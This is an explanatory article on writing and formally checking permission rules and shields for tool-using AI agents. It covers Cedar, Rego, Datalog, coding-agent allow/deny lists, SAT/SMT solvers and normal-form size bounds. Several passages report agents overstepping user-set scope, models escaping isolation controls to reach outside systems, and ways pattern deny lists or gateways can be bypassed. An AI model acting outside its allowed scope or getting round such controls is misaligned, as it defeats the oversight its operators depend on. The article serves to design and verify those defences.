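# Writing and checking permission rules and shields for AI agents: normal forms, compact encodings and solvers

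## Permission rules, requests and shields

An AI agent is a program in which a language model acts by calling tools, which are functions that do things like look up a customer record, pay out money or send a message. The model only produces text. When that text contains a tool call, ordinary software around the model reads the tool's name and arguments and runs the function. Permission rules determine which calls may run. They are based on the access rules that operating systems and databases have long applied to human users. Engineers analyse them using mathematical logic. An engineer writes the rules as a formula, and a program works out what the formula allows.

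Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reports that several US banks are restricting the credentials and systems their own agents can use. It says the restrictions follow a July test in which OpenAI models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet and exploited software flaws to enter outside systems.

### A checkpoint outside the model

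A *request* is one proposed tool call with its arguments and the facts known about it: who is asking, about what, and in what state. The *enforcement point* is a program outside the model that receives each request before the tool does. It looks up the facts, evaluates the rules, and either passes the call on or blocks it.

A company could instead write its rules into the model's instructions. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and advises against it wherever a hard mechanism is available, because a prompt guides the model's choices but doesn't guarantee them. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 286 tasks where the user's instruction set the scope but out-of-scope actions were still technically possible. Agents took such an action in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. Setting the models to reason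 harder made almost no difference (19.1% against 19.3%). The researchers built the tasks from 44 documented cases of overstepping, so the figure describes awkward situations and probably not ordinary use. Still, all 24 combinations of model, software and reasoning effort overstepped in at least 10% of runs.

*Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, an AWS post about its own product, argues that the model's plan cannot be trusted, so the model cannot also enforce the rules. Checks inside each tool's code are more robust than prompts, but they become hard to audit when they are spread across many tools. AWS therefore routes calls through one gateway, which blocks any call that no rule allows. This protects only traffic through the gateway, so an agent with another way to reach the payment system, such as a leaked password and a command line, can bypass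 the rules.

It also matters where a rule's facts come from. In AWS's example of a bulk discount, the customer's tier is safe to use because it comes from a login token that the model cannot alter. The order quantity comes from the model's own tool call, but it is safe to use because it is the value on which the tool will act. A limit on it holds as long as the enforcement point passes on exactly the arguments it checked. A rule must never rely on the model's claims about the world. In *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), the enforcement point collects facts only from real tool results and from what the user writes, so an agent's assertion that a supervisor has approved a refund has no effect.

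Systems differ in what happens after a refusal. The enforcer in *Sapien* (2026) returns the denial to the agent, which can then try something else, so a person doesn't have to rule on every blocked call. *Agentao* (2026), a framework for running agents, has a decision function that takes the tool, the arguments, the current state and the policy, and returns ALLOW, DENY or PROMPT, which means asking a person. This can still be treated as a yes-or-no decision by counting PROMPT as a no for the moment. If the person agrees, the approval becomes a fact in a new request, which the rules can then allow.

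### The refund agent

Take a customer-service agent with the tools `read_record`, `issue_refund` and `send_email`, and four rules:

- R1 permits a refund if the caller owns the order and the amount is at most 500.
- R2 permits a refund if a supervisor approved it.
- R3 denies any refund on a frozen account.
- R4 denies external email after the agent has read a confidential record, until a human approves.

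A *permit rule* is a condition on requests that yields a permit when it holds, as R1 does for a small refund to the order's owner. A *deny rule* yields a denial, as R3 does for a frozen account. A *rule set* consists of all the permit and deny rules in force, plus two conventions. *Default deny* means that the enforcement point blocks any request that no permit rule matches. For example, it blocks a refund of 900 without approval, although none of the four rules forbids it. *Deny-overrides* means that a request is denied if any deny rule matches it, even if permit rules match it too. Under default deny, R1 to R4 alone would not let the agent read records or write email, so the example also assumes a plain permit rule for each of those tools.

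Suppose a customer asks for a refund of 320 on her own order. No supervisor is involved and her account is in good standing. R1 matches because she owns the order and 320 is at most 500. R2 and R3 do not match, and R4 does not apply because it concerns email. One permit rule matches and no deny rule does, so the refund goes out.

Another customer wants 900 back on his own order. A supervisor has approved it, but the account is frozen. R1 fails on the amount, while R2 and R3 both match. Deny-overrides resolves the conflict, so the enforcement point blocks the call. Under the opposite convention, the same four rules would have allowed the refund despite the freeze, so the conventions must be considered part of the rule set. Deny-overrides also gives the same result whatever the order of evaluation, which is one reason Cedar, the open-source rule language in AWS's product, uses it.

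### The rule set as a formula

Each condition in R1 to R3 is either true or false of a given request. Write `owns` for "the caller owns the order", `small` for "the amount is at most 500", `approved` for "a supervisor approved the refund" and `frozen` for "the account is frozen". Then the decision on a refund is

`refund_ok = ((owns AND small) OR approved) AND NOT frozen`

Any rule set with default deny and deny-overrides allows a request exactly when at least one permit condition holds and no deny condition does. The rule set is a function that takes a request and returns yes or no, so two rule sets written differently are the same policy if they return the same answer on every request.

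Formulas are built from *literals*, which are yes-or-no conditions or their negations, such as `frozen` and `NOT frozen`. A formula is *satisfiable* if some combination of values makes it true. For example, `approved AND NOT frozen` is satisfiable, but `frozen AND NOT frozen` is not. An unsatisfiable permit rule never permits anything, and such rules are easy to write. AWS gives the example of a rule that permits refunds to customers whose tier equals "Gold" *and* equals "Platinum", where the writer meant "or". The rule is unsatisfiable because no customer has two tiers.

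R4 is harder to express as a rule because it depends on the agent's earlier actions as well as the current call. The usual remedy is a *monitor*, a small state machine that updates its state as calls happen. For R4 it needs one bit, `exposed`, which turns on when the agent reads a confidential record and off when a human approves. If the rule can test that bit as a fact, R4 becomes an ordinary deny rule: block `send_email` if the recipient is external and `exposed` is on.

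### Why testing runs out

The refund formula has four conditions, which give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 cases, few enough to check by hand. Five are permits. In four of these, a supervisor approved the refund and the account is not frozen. In the fifth, the owner asks for a small amount without approval. In two of the five, the caller does not own the order, which is easy to miss when reading the rules. R2 has no condition on ownership, so when a supervisor approves a refund under it, the money goes to whoever asked. That may be deliberate, or the person who wrote R2 may have assumed that R1's ownership condition carried over.

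Each further condition doubles the number of cases. Thirty conditions, which is not many for a company with a few dozen tools, give 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 cases. Yu and colleagues describe an earlier project, by Zwerdling and colleagues, that scored the guard code for an airline agent with 61 hand-written tests. With thirty conditions, 61 tests would check one case in about 17.6 million. That ratio somewhat understates the tests' coverage, since one well-chosen test often stands for a great many cases that the rules treat alike. But the tester has to guess which cases those are, and a wrong guess can leave a mistake undetected.

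Checking every case by brute force is practical only when there are few conditions. Yu and colleagues report that their enforcement point takes microseconds per decision. At one microsecond per case, a machine could check the billion or so combinations of thirty yes-or-no conditions in about 18 minutes, but sixty conditions would take about 36,500 years. These estimates also assume that every condition is yes-or-no, whereas a refund amount or an email address can take many values.

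A *SAT solver* is a program that avoids this enumeration. Given a yes-or-no formula, it either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist, using inference to rule out large blocks of cases at a time. (Most solvers accept only formulas in one fixed form, but translations such as the Tseitin encoding efficiently convert a rule set into that form.) To check a rule set, an engineer states a property that should hold and uses the solver to look for a violation. For the property "no frozen account gets a refund", the solver checks whether `refund_ok AND frozen` is satisfiable. It is not, so the property holds in all sixteen cases, and the same result would be just as conclusive if there were a billion.

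To check the property "no refund exceeds 500", the solver looks for values that satisfy `refund_ok AND NOT small`. It returns `approved` true, `small` false and `frozen` false. These values describe a *counterexample*, a concrete request that violates the property, such as an approved refund of 900 on an active account. The counterexample shows that the rules and the property disagree, but not which one is wrong, so a person has to decide which to change.

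Counterexamples are most useful where intuition misleads. In one of AWS's examples, a rule permits bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 units, except for limited-edition goods. An engineer then changes the exception to apply only to orders of more than 200 units. This narrows the exception, so the rule permits more discounts than before, even though its text is longer and looks stricter. For example, an order for 73 limited-edition units, which the old rule denied a discount, now gets one.

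A plain SAT solver treats `small` as a label with no meaning. If another rule mentions "the amount is at most 1,000", the solver can treat a refund as at most 500 but not at most 1,000, and might return this impossible request as a counterexample. An *SMT solver* adds theories of numbers, strings and sets to the search. It rejects the combination because no number satisfies it, and when it finds a violation it can return an actual amount, such as 501.

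### Enforcing, checking and shielding

Enforcing a rule means deciding a single request when it arrives, using the facts at that moment, while checking a rule set means establishing something about every possible request before deployment, without running an agent. Either can succeed while the other fails. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for agents' plans, where verification determines whether a safety property holds and enforcement intervenes when it does not.

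Yu and colleagues report that, on the airline tasks of a customer-service benchmark, their enforcement point cut the share of state-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6%. But an enforcement point also enforces rules that are wrong. When the team had a language model turn the written policy into rules, the clause "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user had authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could have got past it. The team's checks caught the defect before the rule went live, using only the rule and the tool descriptions, without a solver. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which enforces rules written in a logic-programming language, notes that returning the same decision every time does not make its rules' decisions correct, and that passing a benchmark does not show that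 the rules cover every tool or workflow.

Faults of this kind often come from how rules interact. In another pair of rules from AWS, one permits gold customers refunds below 100, and the other denies gold and platinum customers refunds below 500. Each rule makes sense alone, but under deny-overrides the permit has no effect, which only a check of the whole set can reveal.

Checking can prove that a rule's formula never allows a refund to a frozen account, but the proof assumes that the value of `frozen` is correct. If the account database reports a freeze an hour late, the enforcement point can evaluate `frozen` as false and allow the refund, even though the proof about the formula is still valid.

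A *shield* is an enforcement component that blocks or replaces any action after which a violation could no longer be prevented, even if the action itself breaks no rule. Ordinary enforcement does not do this. Dantas and colleagues find that the guarantees of runtime monitoring, the most mature way of enforcing rules on agents, cover only single steps or short horizons.

That is enough for R4 as it stands, because the enforcement point can always block the external email when the agent tries to send it. But suppose `send_email` can also schedule messages, and scheduled messages can't be recalled. At 2:00 the agent schedules an email to an outside address for 3:00, which is allowed because `exposed` is off. At 2:50 it asks to read a confidential record, and the agent is allowed to read records. If it reads this one, however, the email will go out at 3:00 in breach of R4 unless a human approves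 within ten minutes. The shield can't rely on that approval, so it blocks the read or delays it until the email has been sent.

To do this, the shield needs a model of what happens after each call, which R1 to R3 did not require. In shield synthesis, an algorithm uses such a model to work backwards from the violations to the last states from which they can still be avoided. The drawback is that the agent, and the customer waiting for an answer, will sometimes get a refusal that can't be traced to any single rule.

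## Rule languages for agents and what each can express

R1, R2 and R3 each concern a single call. R4 depends on earlier calls, and rules about sequences have their own languages. The languages now used for single-call rules differ in which conditions a rule can test, and so in whether they can express "the account is frozen". They also differ in how they combine rules into one decision, and there are exact theorems about which policies a given way of combining rules can never produce.

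### Pattern lists in coding agents

Coding agents edit files and run shell commands on a developer's machine. According to Anthropic's documentation, a developer using Claude Code sorts patterns into three lists. An allow rule lets matching calls run without approval, an ask rule prompts a person for approval, and a deny rule blocks the call. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. A pattern names a tool and may add a specifier in parentheses. For example, `Bash(git log *)` covers every shell command that starts with `git log`, because the star stands for any text.

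The refund agent's tools would reach Claude Code through MCP, a standard protocol for connecting tools to agents. If the tool server has the name `shop`, this is as close as a settings file can get to R1, R2 and R3:

```
{ "permissions": {
    "allow": ["mcp__shop__read_record"],
    "ask":   ["mcp__shop__issue_refund"] } }
```

Every refund now goes to a person, who applies the three rules by hand. Claude Code skips any rule in a settings file that puts parentheses after the name of an MCP tool, so rules in that file can't test the tool's arguments. A deny rule on the command line can test one parameter, but only against an exact value or a wildcard pattern. The developer could block refunds of exactly 900, but the syntax has no comparison for "more than 500". Ownership, approval and freezes don't appear in the call, so no pattern can match them.

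OpenAI's *Rules* describes a similar scheme for commands that the coding agent Codex runs outside its sandbox, which otherwise limits what a command can access. Each rule gives the opening words of a command and a decision (`allow`, `prompt` or `forbidden`), and the strictest matching rule wins. If a company wrapped its refund function in a command called `refund issue`, the closest rule would be `prefix_rule(pattern = ["refund", "issue"], decision = "prompt")`. OpenAI's engineers use such rules themselves, and according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, common harmless commands run without approval, while the rules can block specific dangerous commands or hold them for review.

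Rule lists this simple can be checked without a solver. One Codex rule makes another redundant if its pattern is a prefix of the other's and its decision is at least as strict, which a reader can see by comparing the two. A Codex rule can also include examples of commands it should and should not match, and Codex tests these when it loads the file.

Such a check examines only the text of a command, not its effects. OpenAI's example rule for `gh pr view` does not match `gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888`, because an option comes before the word `view`. Anthropic's example pattern `Bash(curl http://github.com/ *)` is meant to restrict downloads to GitHub, but it misses addresses that begin with `https` and addresses stored in a variable. A missed match in an allow list usually leads to one extra prompt, but in a deny list it can let the command through. Anthropic warns that a deny rule on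 a shell command "isn't a security boundary around the program". For a firm limit on file or network access, it recommends the sandbox, which doesn't depend on how the agent words the command.

### Cedar

Cedar rules can test facts that the call does not contain. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, describe rules with three parts: an effect, which is `permit` or `forbid`; a scope, which limits the rule to certain callers, actions and resources; and optional conditions after `when` or `unless`. R1, R2 and R3 become:

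```
permit (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { resource.owner == principal && context.amount <= 500 };

permit (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.supervisor_approved };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { resource.account.frozen };
```

The `principal` is the caller and the `resource` is the order. The application puts other facts about the request in the `context` record. Default deny and deny-overrides are built into the language, so users don't have to write rules for them.

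The application still has to supply the facts that a Cedar policy checks. AWS's example policies for its agent gateway use the login token, the arguments of the tool call and the system clock, none of which holds an account's current status. One example denies refunds more than 90 days after the order date, but it reads that date from the tool call. The model writes the tool call and could get the date wrong, and nothing in Cedar's syntax marks the date as unreliable.

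Cedar's designers left out side effects, stored state and general loops. The grammar in Cutler and colleagues' paper has operators for testing whether a set contains certain members, but none for testing an arbitrary condition on every member. It allows multiplication only by a fixed integer, so if a rule limits price times quantity, the application must compute the total and pass it in. The operator `in` follows the group hierarchy up any number of levels, so a rule can cover everyone in a department without listing its teams.

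In return, evaluation always ends. A validator checks the rules against a schema, which declares the application's types and actions, and catches misspelled attributes, type errors and conditions that can never hold. The restrictions also allow an exact translation into a form that an SMT solver can decide. On the paper's example policies, translating and solving a question took 75.1 milliseconds on average. AWS's gateway uses a related technique, partial evaluation, to find tools that the rules would deny whatever the arguments, and omits them from the list the agent sees.

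### Rego, by way of Omega

Rego is the rule language of the Open Policy Agent, an open-source decision engine. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, use it inside Omega, a system for running agents on cloud machines whose operator they do not trust. People write Omega's rules in a smaller language, and a compiler turns them into Rego. The smaller language joins predicates with AND, OR and NOT, and the predicates test things like the name of the function, the value of an argument or the number of calls so far. R1 to R3 fit into one formula:

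```
refund :- functionIs("issue_refund")
          ∧ ((isInList(argVal("order"), owned) ∧ le(argVal("amount"), 500))
             ∨ userAllows("issue_refund"))
          ∧ ¬isInList(argVal("account"), frozen)
```

`le` means "less than or equal to", and `userAllows` asks a person for permission. Omega has no predicate that looks up an order's owner or an account's status. The lists `owned` and `frozen` are template variables whose values are supplied with the task. For the refund agent, the company's software would have to fill them in, because a customer who supplied `owned` herself could list other people's orders. Accounts frozen after the task starts would not be in `frozen`.

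In Rego, the same policy looks roughly like this:

```
default allow := false

eligible if {
    input.order in data.owned
    input.amount <= 500
}
eligible if input.approved

allow if {
    input.tool == "issue_refund"
    eligible
    not input.account in data.frozen
}
```

Lines inside braces are combined with AND, and two rules with the same name are combined with OR. The policy has no separate deny rule because the freeze is now a negated condition inside the permit.

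Omega's language has no recursion or general loops, but it does have a predicate for testing every element of a list, which Cedar's published grammar lacks. Bodea and colleagues say that the compiler checks that predicates and operators are correctly formed. Such a check can miss a misspelled function name. As printed, their sample rule against repeated purchases permits `buy_item` as long as `but_item` has been called at most once. If no function of that name exists, the count stays at zero and the agent can buy any number of guitars. Cedar's validator is designed to catch mistakes of this sort. Omega's formal proofs cover its attestation protocol, which lets a user confirm which software produced a result, but they do not cover rule sets.

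### Datalog

Datalog is an older language, developed for querying databases. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, use it in FORGE, a monitor that evaluates rules before each action an agent takes. The refund rules become:

```
Allow(a) :- Refund(a, order, amount), Caller(a, person),
            Owns(person, order), amount <= 500.
Allow(a) :- Refund(a, order, _), Approved(a).
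Deny(a)  :- Refund(a, order, _), Account(order, acct), Frozen(acct).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and the underscore stands for any value. FORGE blocks the action if it can derive `Deny(a)`, allows it if it can derive only `Allow(a)`, and otherwise applies the operator's chosen default. Datalog treats a fact as false if it is neither stored nor derivable. If an account's `Frozen` fact is missing, FORGE therefore treats the account as not frozen and allows the refund if either permit rule matches.

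Datalog also has recursion, in which a rule refers to its own conclusion. Suppose R2 should accept approval from anyone above the caller in the company, at whatever distance:

```
Above(x, y) :- Manages(x, y).
Above(x, z) :- Manages(x, y), Above(y, z).
```

Recursion lets a Datalog rule follow a chain of any length, without fixing the number of levels in advance. FORGE uses recursion to trace influence, so an email counts as tainted if it depends on an untrusted document, either directly or through other items. Cedar can follow such a chain only if the application has already arranged it as a hierarchy of groups, whereas a Datalog author can define any such relation in the rules.

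FORGE's version of Datalog restricts negation. A rule may test that a fact is absent only after the engine has derived every fact of that kind, which excludes circular rules such as "permit this if it is not permitted". With this restriction, evaluation always ends with a single result on any finite set of facts, and for a fixed set of rules the time grows at most polynomially with the number of facts. On a customer-service benchmark, the median decision took less than a millisecond.

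Analysis before deployment is weaker for FORGE than for Cedar. Palumbo and colleagues say that checks for contradictions and redundant rules are not always complete when the rules are fully recursive. FORGE also lets a rule call outside functions, including machine-learning classifiers. Because the code behind such a function is not part of the rules, an analysis can treat the function only as a condition that might be true or false.

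### Minterms and convex sets

*Expressiveness and Convertibility of Rule-Based Access Control Policies* (Masoumzadeh, Narendran and Iyer, 2026) studies how rules combine, regardless of what their conditions mean. Its framework defines a rule language by four choices: whether a rule may test that a condition is false; whether rules may permit, deny or both; what the default is; and how conflicts are resolved. A rule applies when all of its conditions hold. A rule may also have the condition `true`, which matches every request.

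A *minterm* is one complete case, written as an AND that contains every condition exactly once, either plain or negated. For the refund agent, `owns AND small AND NOT approved AND NOT frozen` is a minterm, and it describes the request from the customer who wanted 320 back on her own order. Exactly one minterm is true of any request, so a policy amounts to the set of minterms it permits. The refund agent's four conditions give sixteen minterms, and its policy permits five of them.

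Minterms have a partial order, in which one lies below another if every condition true in the first is also true in the second. For example, the minterm where only `approved` holds lies below the one where only `approved` and `frozen` hold. The minterm where only `owns` holds is neither above nor below either of these.

If a rule without negated conditions matches a minterm, it also matches every minterm above that one, because making more conditions true cannot stop the rule from matching. Masoumzadeh and colleagues call a set of minterms with this property *upward-closed*. They call a set *convex* if, whenever it contains two minterms, one above the other, it also contains every minterm between them.

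If a rule language uses default deny with deny-overrides and its conditions contain no negation, the set of minterms that the rules permit is always convex. Suppose the rules permit the minterms low and high, and middle lies above low and below high. Some permit rule matches low, so it also matches middle. A deny rule that matched middle would also match high, which is permitted, so no deny rule matches middle. The rules therefore permit middle.

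Conversely, any convex set can be written this way. For each lowest minterm in the set, the engineer writes a permit rule that lists its true conditions. For each minterm that is neither in the set nor below any member of it, she writes a deny rule the same way. Any minterm that matches a permit rule and no deny rule has a member of the set at or below it and another at or above it, so by convexity it belongs to the set. Applied to the refund policy, this method reproduces R1 to R3 once redundant rules are removed. The lowest permitted minterms are the one with only `owns` and `small` true and the one with only `approved` true, and a single deny rule on `frozen` covers every minterm that needs a deny rule.

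### A policy with a gap

Suppose the company takes returns. Let `collected` mean that the carrier has picked up the parcel, and let `arrived` mean that the warehouse has received it. A refund is allowed if both are true, because the return is complete, or if neither is true, because the company sometimes lets the customer keep the goods. If only one is true, the parcel is in transit or a record is wrong, and the refund should wait.

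The rules must permit a refund when neither condition holds. Without negation, only a permit rule with the condition `true` matches that case, and it matches the other three cases too. The case in which only `collected` holds therefore needs a deny rule. Its condition must be `collected` or `true`, and either one also matches the completed return. Because deny rules override permit rules, a customer who has sent everything back gets no refund. Adding permit rules can't fix this, because the rules must permit "neither" and "both" but not the case between them, in which only `collected` holds.

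With negated conditions, two permit rules are enough: `collected AND arrived`, and `NOT collected AND NOT arrived`. Under *first-applicable* order, in which the earliest matching rule decides, four rules without negation do the same job:

1. permit if `collected AND arrived`
2. deny if `collected`
3. deny if `arrived`
4. permit if `true`

Masoumzadeh and colleagues prove that both methods work for every policy. With negation, the engineer can write one permit rule for each permitted minterm. With first-applicable order, she writes one rule for every minterm, starting with the one in which all conditions are true and working down. Each of these rules lists the true conditions of its minterm and gives the desired decision. The rule for a request's own minterm comes before any other rule that matches the request, so the first match gives the right decision.

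| Default | Conflict rule | Negated conditions | Policies it can express |
|---|---|---|---|
| deny | deny-overrides | no | the convex sets |
| permit | permit-overrides | no | sets whose complement is convex |
| deny | permit-overrides | no | the upward-closed sets |
| permit | deny-overrides | no | the downward-closed sets |
| deny | first-applicable | no | all |
| deny | none needed (permit rules only) | yes | all |

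A set is *downward-closed* if, whenever it contains a minterm, it also contains every minterm below it. The upward-closed sets and the downward-closed sets are the only ones that both of the first two rows of the table can express, and each row can also express sets that the other cannot. Only the first row can express the refund policy. The policy denies a request when no condition is true and when every condition is true, but permits an approved refund in between, so its complement has a gap. A company that moved rules R1 to R3 to a system with default permit and permit-overrides could not reproduce them, however it reworded them, unless the new system allowed negated conditions or let the company define new conditions.

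Claude Code's lists are the clearest example of the convex case among agent languages, if we treat an ask as a denial for now. Suppose a developer allows all shell commands, denies `aws *`, and wants to make an exception for `aws s3 ls`. The intended policy permits a command that matches neither `aws` pattern, denies one that matches only the broad pattern, and permits one that matches both. The lists can't express this gap because, according to Anthropic's documentation, an allow rule can't make an exception to a deny rule. Anthropic added a workaround for file paths. `Read(*.env)` followed by `Read(!sample.env)` in the same deny list blocks every file whose name ends in `.env` except `sample.env`. This works only if the exception comes second, so it relies on negation and order, the two features that remove the limit in the theorems.

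Cedar, Omega's language and Datalog all have negation, so each can express every policy over the conditions it can test. The limit on languages without negation also depends on which conditions they can test. An author can still write `amount > 500` as the opposite of `amount <= 500`, or test for the status "active" as well as "frozen". The theorem treats these as separate conditions, so a language that has such opposites can express the same policies without negation.

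### What a language can express and how briefly

Negation and first-applicable order can express everything, but the proofs of this give no useful limit on the number of rules. They may require one rule per minterm, which is over a billion rules for thirty conditions.

A more expressive language can also need more text for a particular policy. Suppose the company has 200 permit rules for refunds and wants to block refunds on frozen accounts. With deny rules, it adds one rule, R3. In a language with negation but only permit rules, it must add `NOT frozen` to all 200, and missing even one leaves a way for frozen accounts to get refunds. If the company wants to deny refunds only when the account is frozen *and* the order is disputed, each permit rule splits into two, one requiring `NOT frozen` and the other `NOT disputed`, so the 200 rules become 400. Masoumzadeh and colleagues note that deny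 rules add no expressive power to a language that already has negated conditions. They are useful there because they keep the rule set short and put each prohibition in one place.

### Restricted or general

The strongest argument for a restricted language is that a program can settle questions about every possible request. AWS argues against writing policies in general-purpose languages like Python, because their programs can have unintended side effects or fail to stop. No procedure can decide, for every possible Python function, whether it ever returns "permit". Masoumzadeh and colleagues add that extra features complicate policies and raise the risk of administrators misconfiguring them. This is plausible, but they assume it and do not measure it.

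Logic that a restricted rule language cannot express has to go somewhere else. For example, Cedar cannot keep the running total needed to cap refunds at 1,000 per customer per month, so the application has to add up the refunds and pass the total in through `context`. A solver's proof that the rules respect the cap does not cover the application code that computes the total.

A general language keeps such logic together and can draw finer distinctions. Palumbo and colleagues found some evidence that this matters in practice when they compared FORGE's recursive rules with a conventional information-flow policy on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether planted instructions can hijack an agent. Attacks rarely succeeded under either policy, and the rates were about the same. In runs without an attack, agents completed 62.5% of tasks under FORGE and 33.2% under the conventional policy. With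 no policy, they completed 83.7%, so even FORGE's finer rules blocked a good deal of legitimate work. The results also depend on how people wrote the two policies, so recursion may not explain the whole difference.

Arbitrary code can express even more. Claude Code can run a *hook*, a shell command that the developer chooses, before each tool call. A hook could look up the order and the account and apply R1 to R3 exactly, which the pattern lists cannot do. But the developer then has only tests and code review to check that the hook is correct.

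Claude Code combines the two approaches by using the lists to limit the hook. According to Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on the same software, a hook that returns "allow" does not skip the deny and ask rules. A call that matches a deny rule stays blocked whatever the hook's code does, so a conclusion drawn from the deny list alone remains valid. (For the refund hook to approve anything by itself, the developer must also take `issue_refund` off the ask list.) This guarantee does not always hold for *mods*, a newer kind of extension that can answer after the hooks have run. On a machine without centrally managed settings, and in a session without a Team or Enterprise login, a mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses.

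## Why normal forms grow exponentially

A flat list of permit rules with negated conditions can express every policy, but some policies that fit into ten lines with nested conditions or deny rules need thousands of lines in this form. For several of these policies, there is a short proof that no shorter flat list over the same conditions exists.

### Three normal forms

A normal form is a restricted shape into which an engineer can bring any formula without changing its meaning. In *negation normal form* (NNF), NOT appears only in front of single conditions, while AND and OR can nest to any depth. The refund formula already has this shape:

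`((owns AND small) OR approved) AND NOT frozen`

The engineer converts other formulas to NNF by pushing each NOT inwards. `NOT (A AND B)` becomes `NOT A OR NOT B`, and `NOT (A OR B)` becomes `NOT A AND NOT B`. The formula barely gets longer, because each condition still appears as often as before.

*Disjunctive normal form* (DNF) is an OR of ANDs of literals. Each AND is a *term*, and the refund formula needs two of them:

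`(owns AND small AND NOT frozen) OR (approved AND NOT frozen)`

*Conjunctive normal form* (CNF) is an AND of ORs of literals. Each OR is a *clause*, and here there are three, the last with a single literal:

`(owns OR approved) AND (small OR approved) AND NOT frozen`

Most SAT solvers take CNF as input. DNF appeals to people who review policies because each term is a complete permit rule. A reviewer who reads `approved AND NOT frozen` knows that every matching refund is permitted, without searching the rest of the file for a deny rule that might override it. DNF also makes simple checks on one or two rules easy. If the conditions are independent, a term is unsatisfiable only when it contains both a condition and its negation. Two terms overlap unless one contains a condition that the other negates. A term is redundant if it contains every literal of another term plus at least one more.

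*A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2002) compares more than a dozen such forms by how short their formulas can be. Form A is at least as succinct as form B if every formula in B has an equivalent in A whose size is at most a fixed polynomial in the size of the original. By this measure, NNF is more succinct than both DNF and CNF, and neither DNF nor CNF is at least as succinct as the other.

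### An AND of ORs

Suppose a refund requires n checks, and the customer can pass each check in two ways. She can prove her identity with a passport or a bank card, prove the purchase with a receipt or an order number, and so on. If `a1` and `b1` are the two ways to pass the first check, the whole rule is

`(a1 OR b1) AND (a2 OR b2) AND ... AND (an OR bn)`

This is CNF with n short clauses. To get DNF, the engineer multiplies out the brackets as in school algebra. Two checks give four terms:

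`(a1 AND a2) OR (a1 AND b2) OR (b1 AND a2) OR (b1 AND b2)`

Each term takes one of the two conditions in every bracket, so n checks give 2ⁿ terms with n conditions each. Ten checks produce 1,024 permit rules, and twenty produce 1,048,576.

To show that no method can find a shorter DNF than multiplying out does, we need two definitions. A term is an *implicant* of the policy if the policy permits every request that the term matches. An implicant is *prime* if deleting any literal from it leaves a term that is not an implicant. All 2ⁿ terms above are prime implicants. For example, deleting `a1` from `a1 AND a2` leaves a rule that permits a customer who has passed only the second check, whom the policy denies.

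Every DNF of the policy has at least 2ⁿ terms. Suppose a customer has exactly one proof for each of the n checks. The policy permits her refund, so some term in the DNF matches her. That term must require all n of her proofs. If it omitted one, such as `a1`, it would still match her after she lost that proof, even though she would then fail the first check. The term also can't require a proof she doesn't have. It therefore requires exactly the proofs she has, so each of the 2ⁿ possible selections of proofs needs its own term.

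Darwiche and Marquis reach the same bound through a result by the logician Willard Quine. A prime implicant is *essential* if the other prime implicants together don't cover everything it matches. Any DNF of a policy has at least as many terms as the policy has essential prime implicants. All 2ⁿ prime implicants of this policy are essential, so any DNF of it has at least 2ⁿ terms.

The proof applies to flat formulas that use only the original conditions. The Tseitin encoding avoids exponential growth by adding variables that stand for parts of the formula, and binary decision diagrams avoid it in many cases by sharing identical subgraphs.

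A policy that is short in DNF can be exponentially long in CNF. The policy `(a1 AND b1) OR ... OR (an AND bn)` is a list of n permit rules with two conditions each, and its shortest CNF has 2ⁿ clauses. Multiplying out thirty such rules for a SAT solver would produce more than a billion clauses.

### Parity

Some policies are long in both flat forms. The returns policy is a small example, because it permits a refund when an even number of its two conditions are true (none or both). Whether a number is even or odd is its *parity*. In a larger example, each of n departments has a switch, and flipping any one of them starts or ends a hold on refunds. Refunds go out when an even number of switches are up.

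Every permit rule for this policy has to mention all n switches. If a rule omitted one, flipping that switch would change the correct decision without changing whether the rule matches. A rule that mentions all n switches matches only one combination, and half of the 2ⁿ combinations deserve a permit, so the DNF needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ terms. With twenty switches, that is 524,288. The same reasoning about the denied combinations shows that the CNF needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ clauses. (Darwiche and Marquis put the number of prime implicants at 2ⁿ, which is twice the correct figure, but their conclusion that the growth is exponential still holds.)

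A company would do better to store the state of the hold as a single fact, so that the rule needs only one condition. Parity is mainly of theoretical interest here, as an example of how switching from one flat form to the other doesn't always help.

### Removing deny rules

Ordinary policies grow in the same way when an engineer rewrites them without deny rules. She may have to do this because she is moving to a system that has only permit rules, or because a comparison tool accepts only permit rules. Masoumzadeh and colleagues treat such conversions between rule models as a problem in its own right and analyse how much computation they take.

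Earlier, one prohibition with two conditions split each of the company's 200 permit rules in two. Further prohibitions multiply the count again. Suppose there is one permit rule for refunds and the fraud team adds ten deny rules with three conditions each. One of them denies a refund if the account is new, the customer paid by gift card and the parcel had no tracking number. As a formula, the rule set is

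`permit AND NOT (x1 AND y1 AND z1) AND ... AND NOT (x10 AND y10 AND z10)`

Pushing the negations inwards turns each deny rule into an OR such as `NOT x1 OR NOT y1 OR NOT z1`, because a deny rule doesn't match if any of its conditions is false. The result is an AND of ten ORs. When the engineer multiplies it out, each term contains one negated condition from each of the ten deny rules. Each deny rule has three conditions to choose from, so the original eleven rules become 3¹⁰ = 59,049 permit rules.

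If the thirty conditions are different and independent, the proof from the previous example applies with three options per bracket instead of two, so no shorter list exists. An eleventh deny rule of the same kind would raise the number of rules to 177,147. If the company started with 200 permit rules that share no conditions with each other or with the deny rules, the ten deny rules would turn them into 11,809,800 rules.

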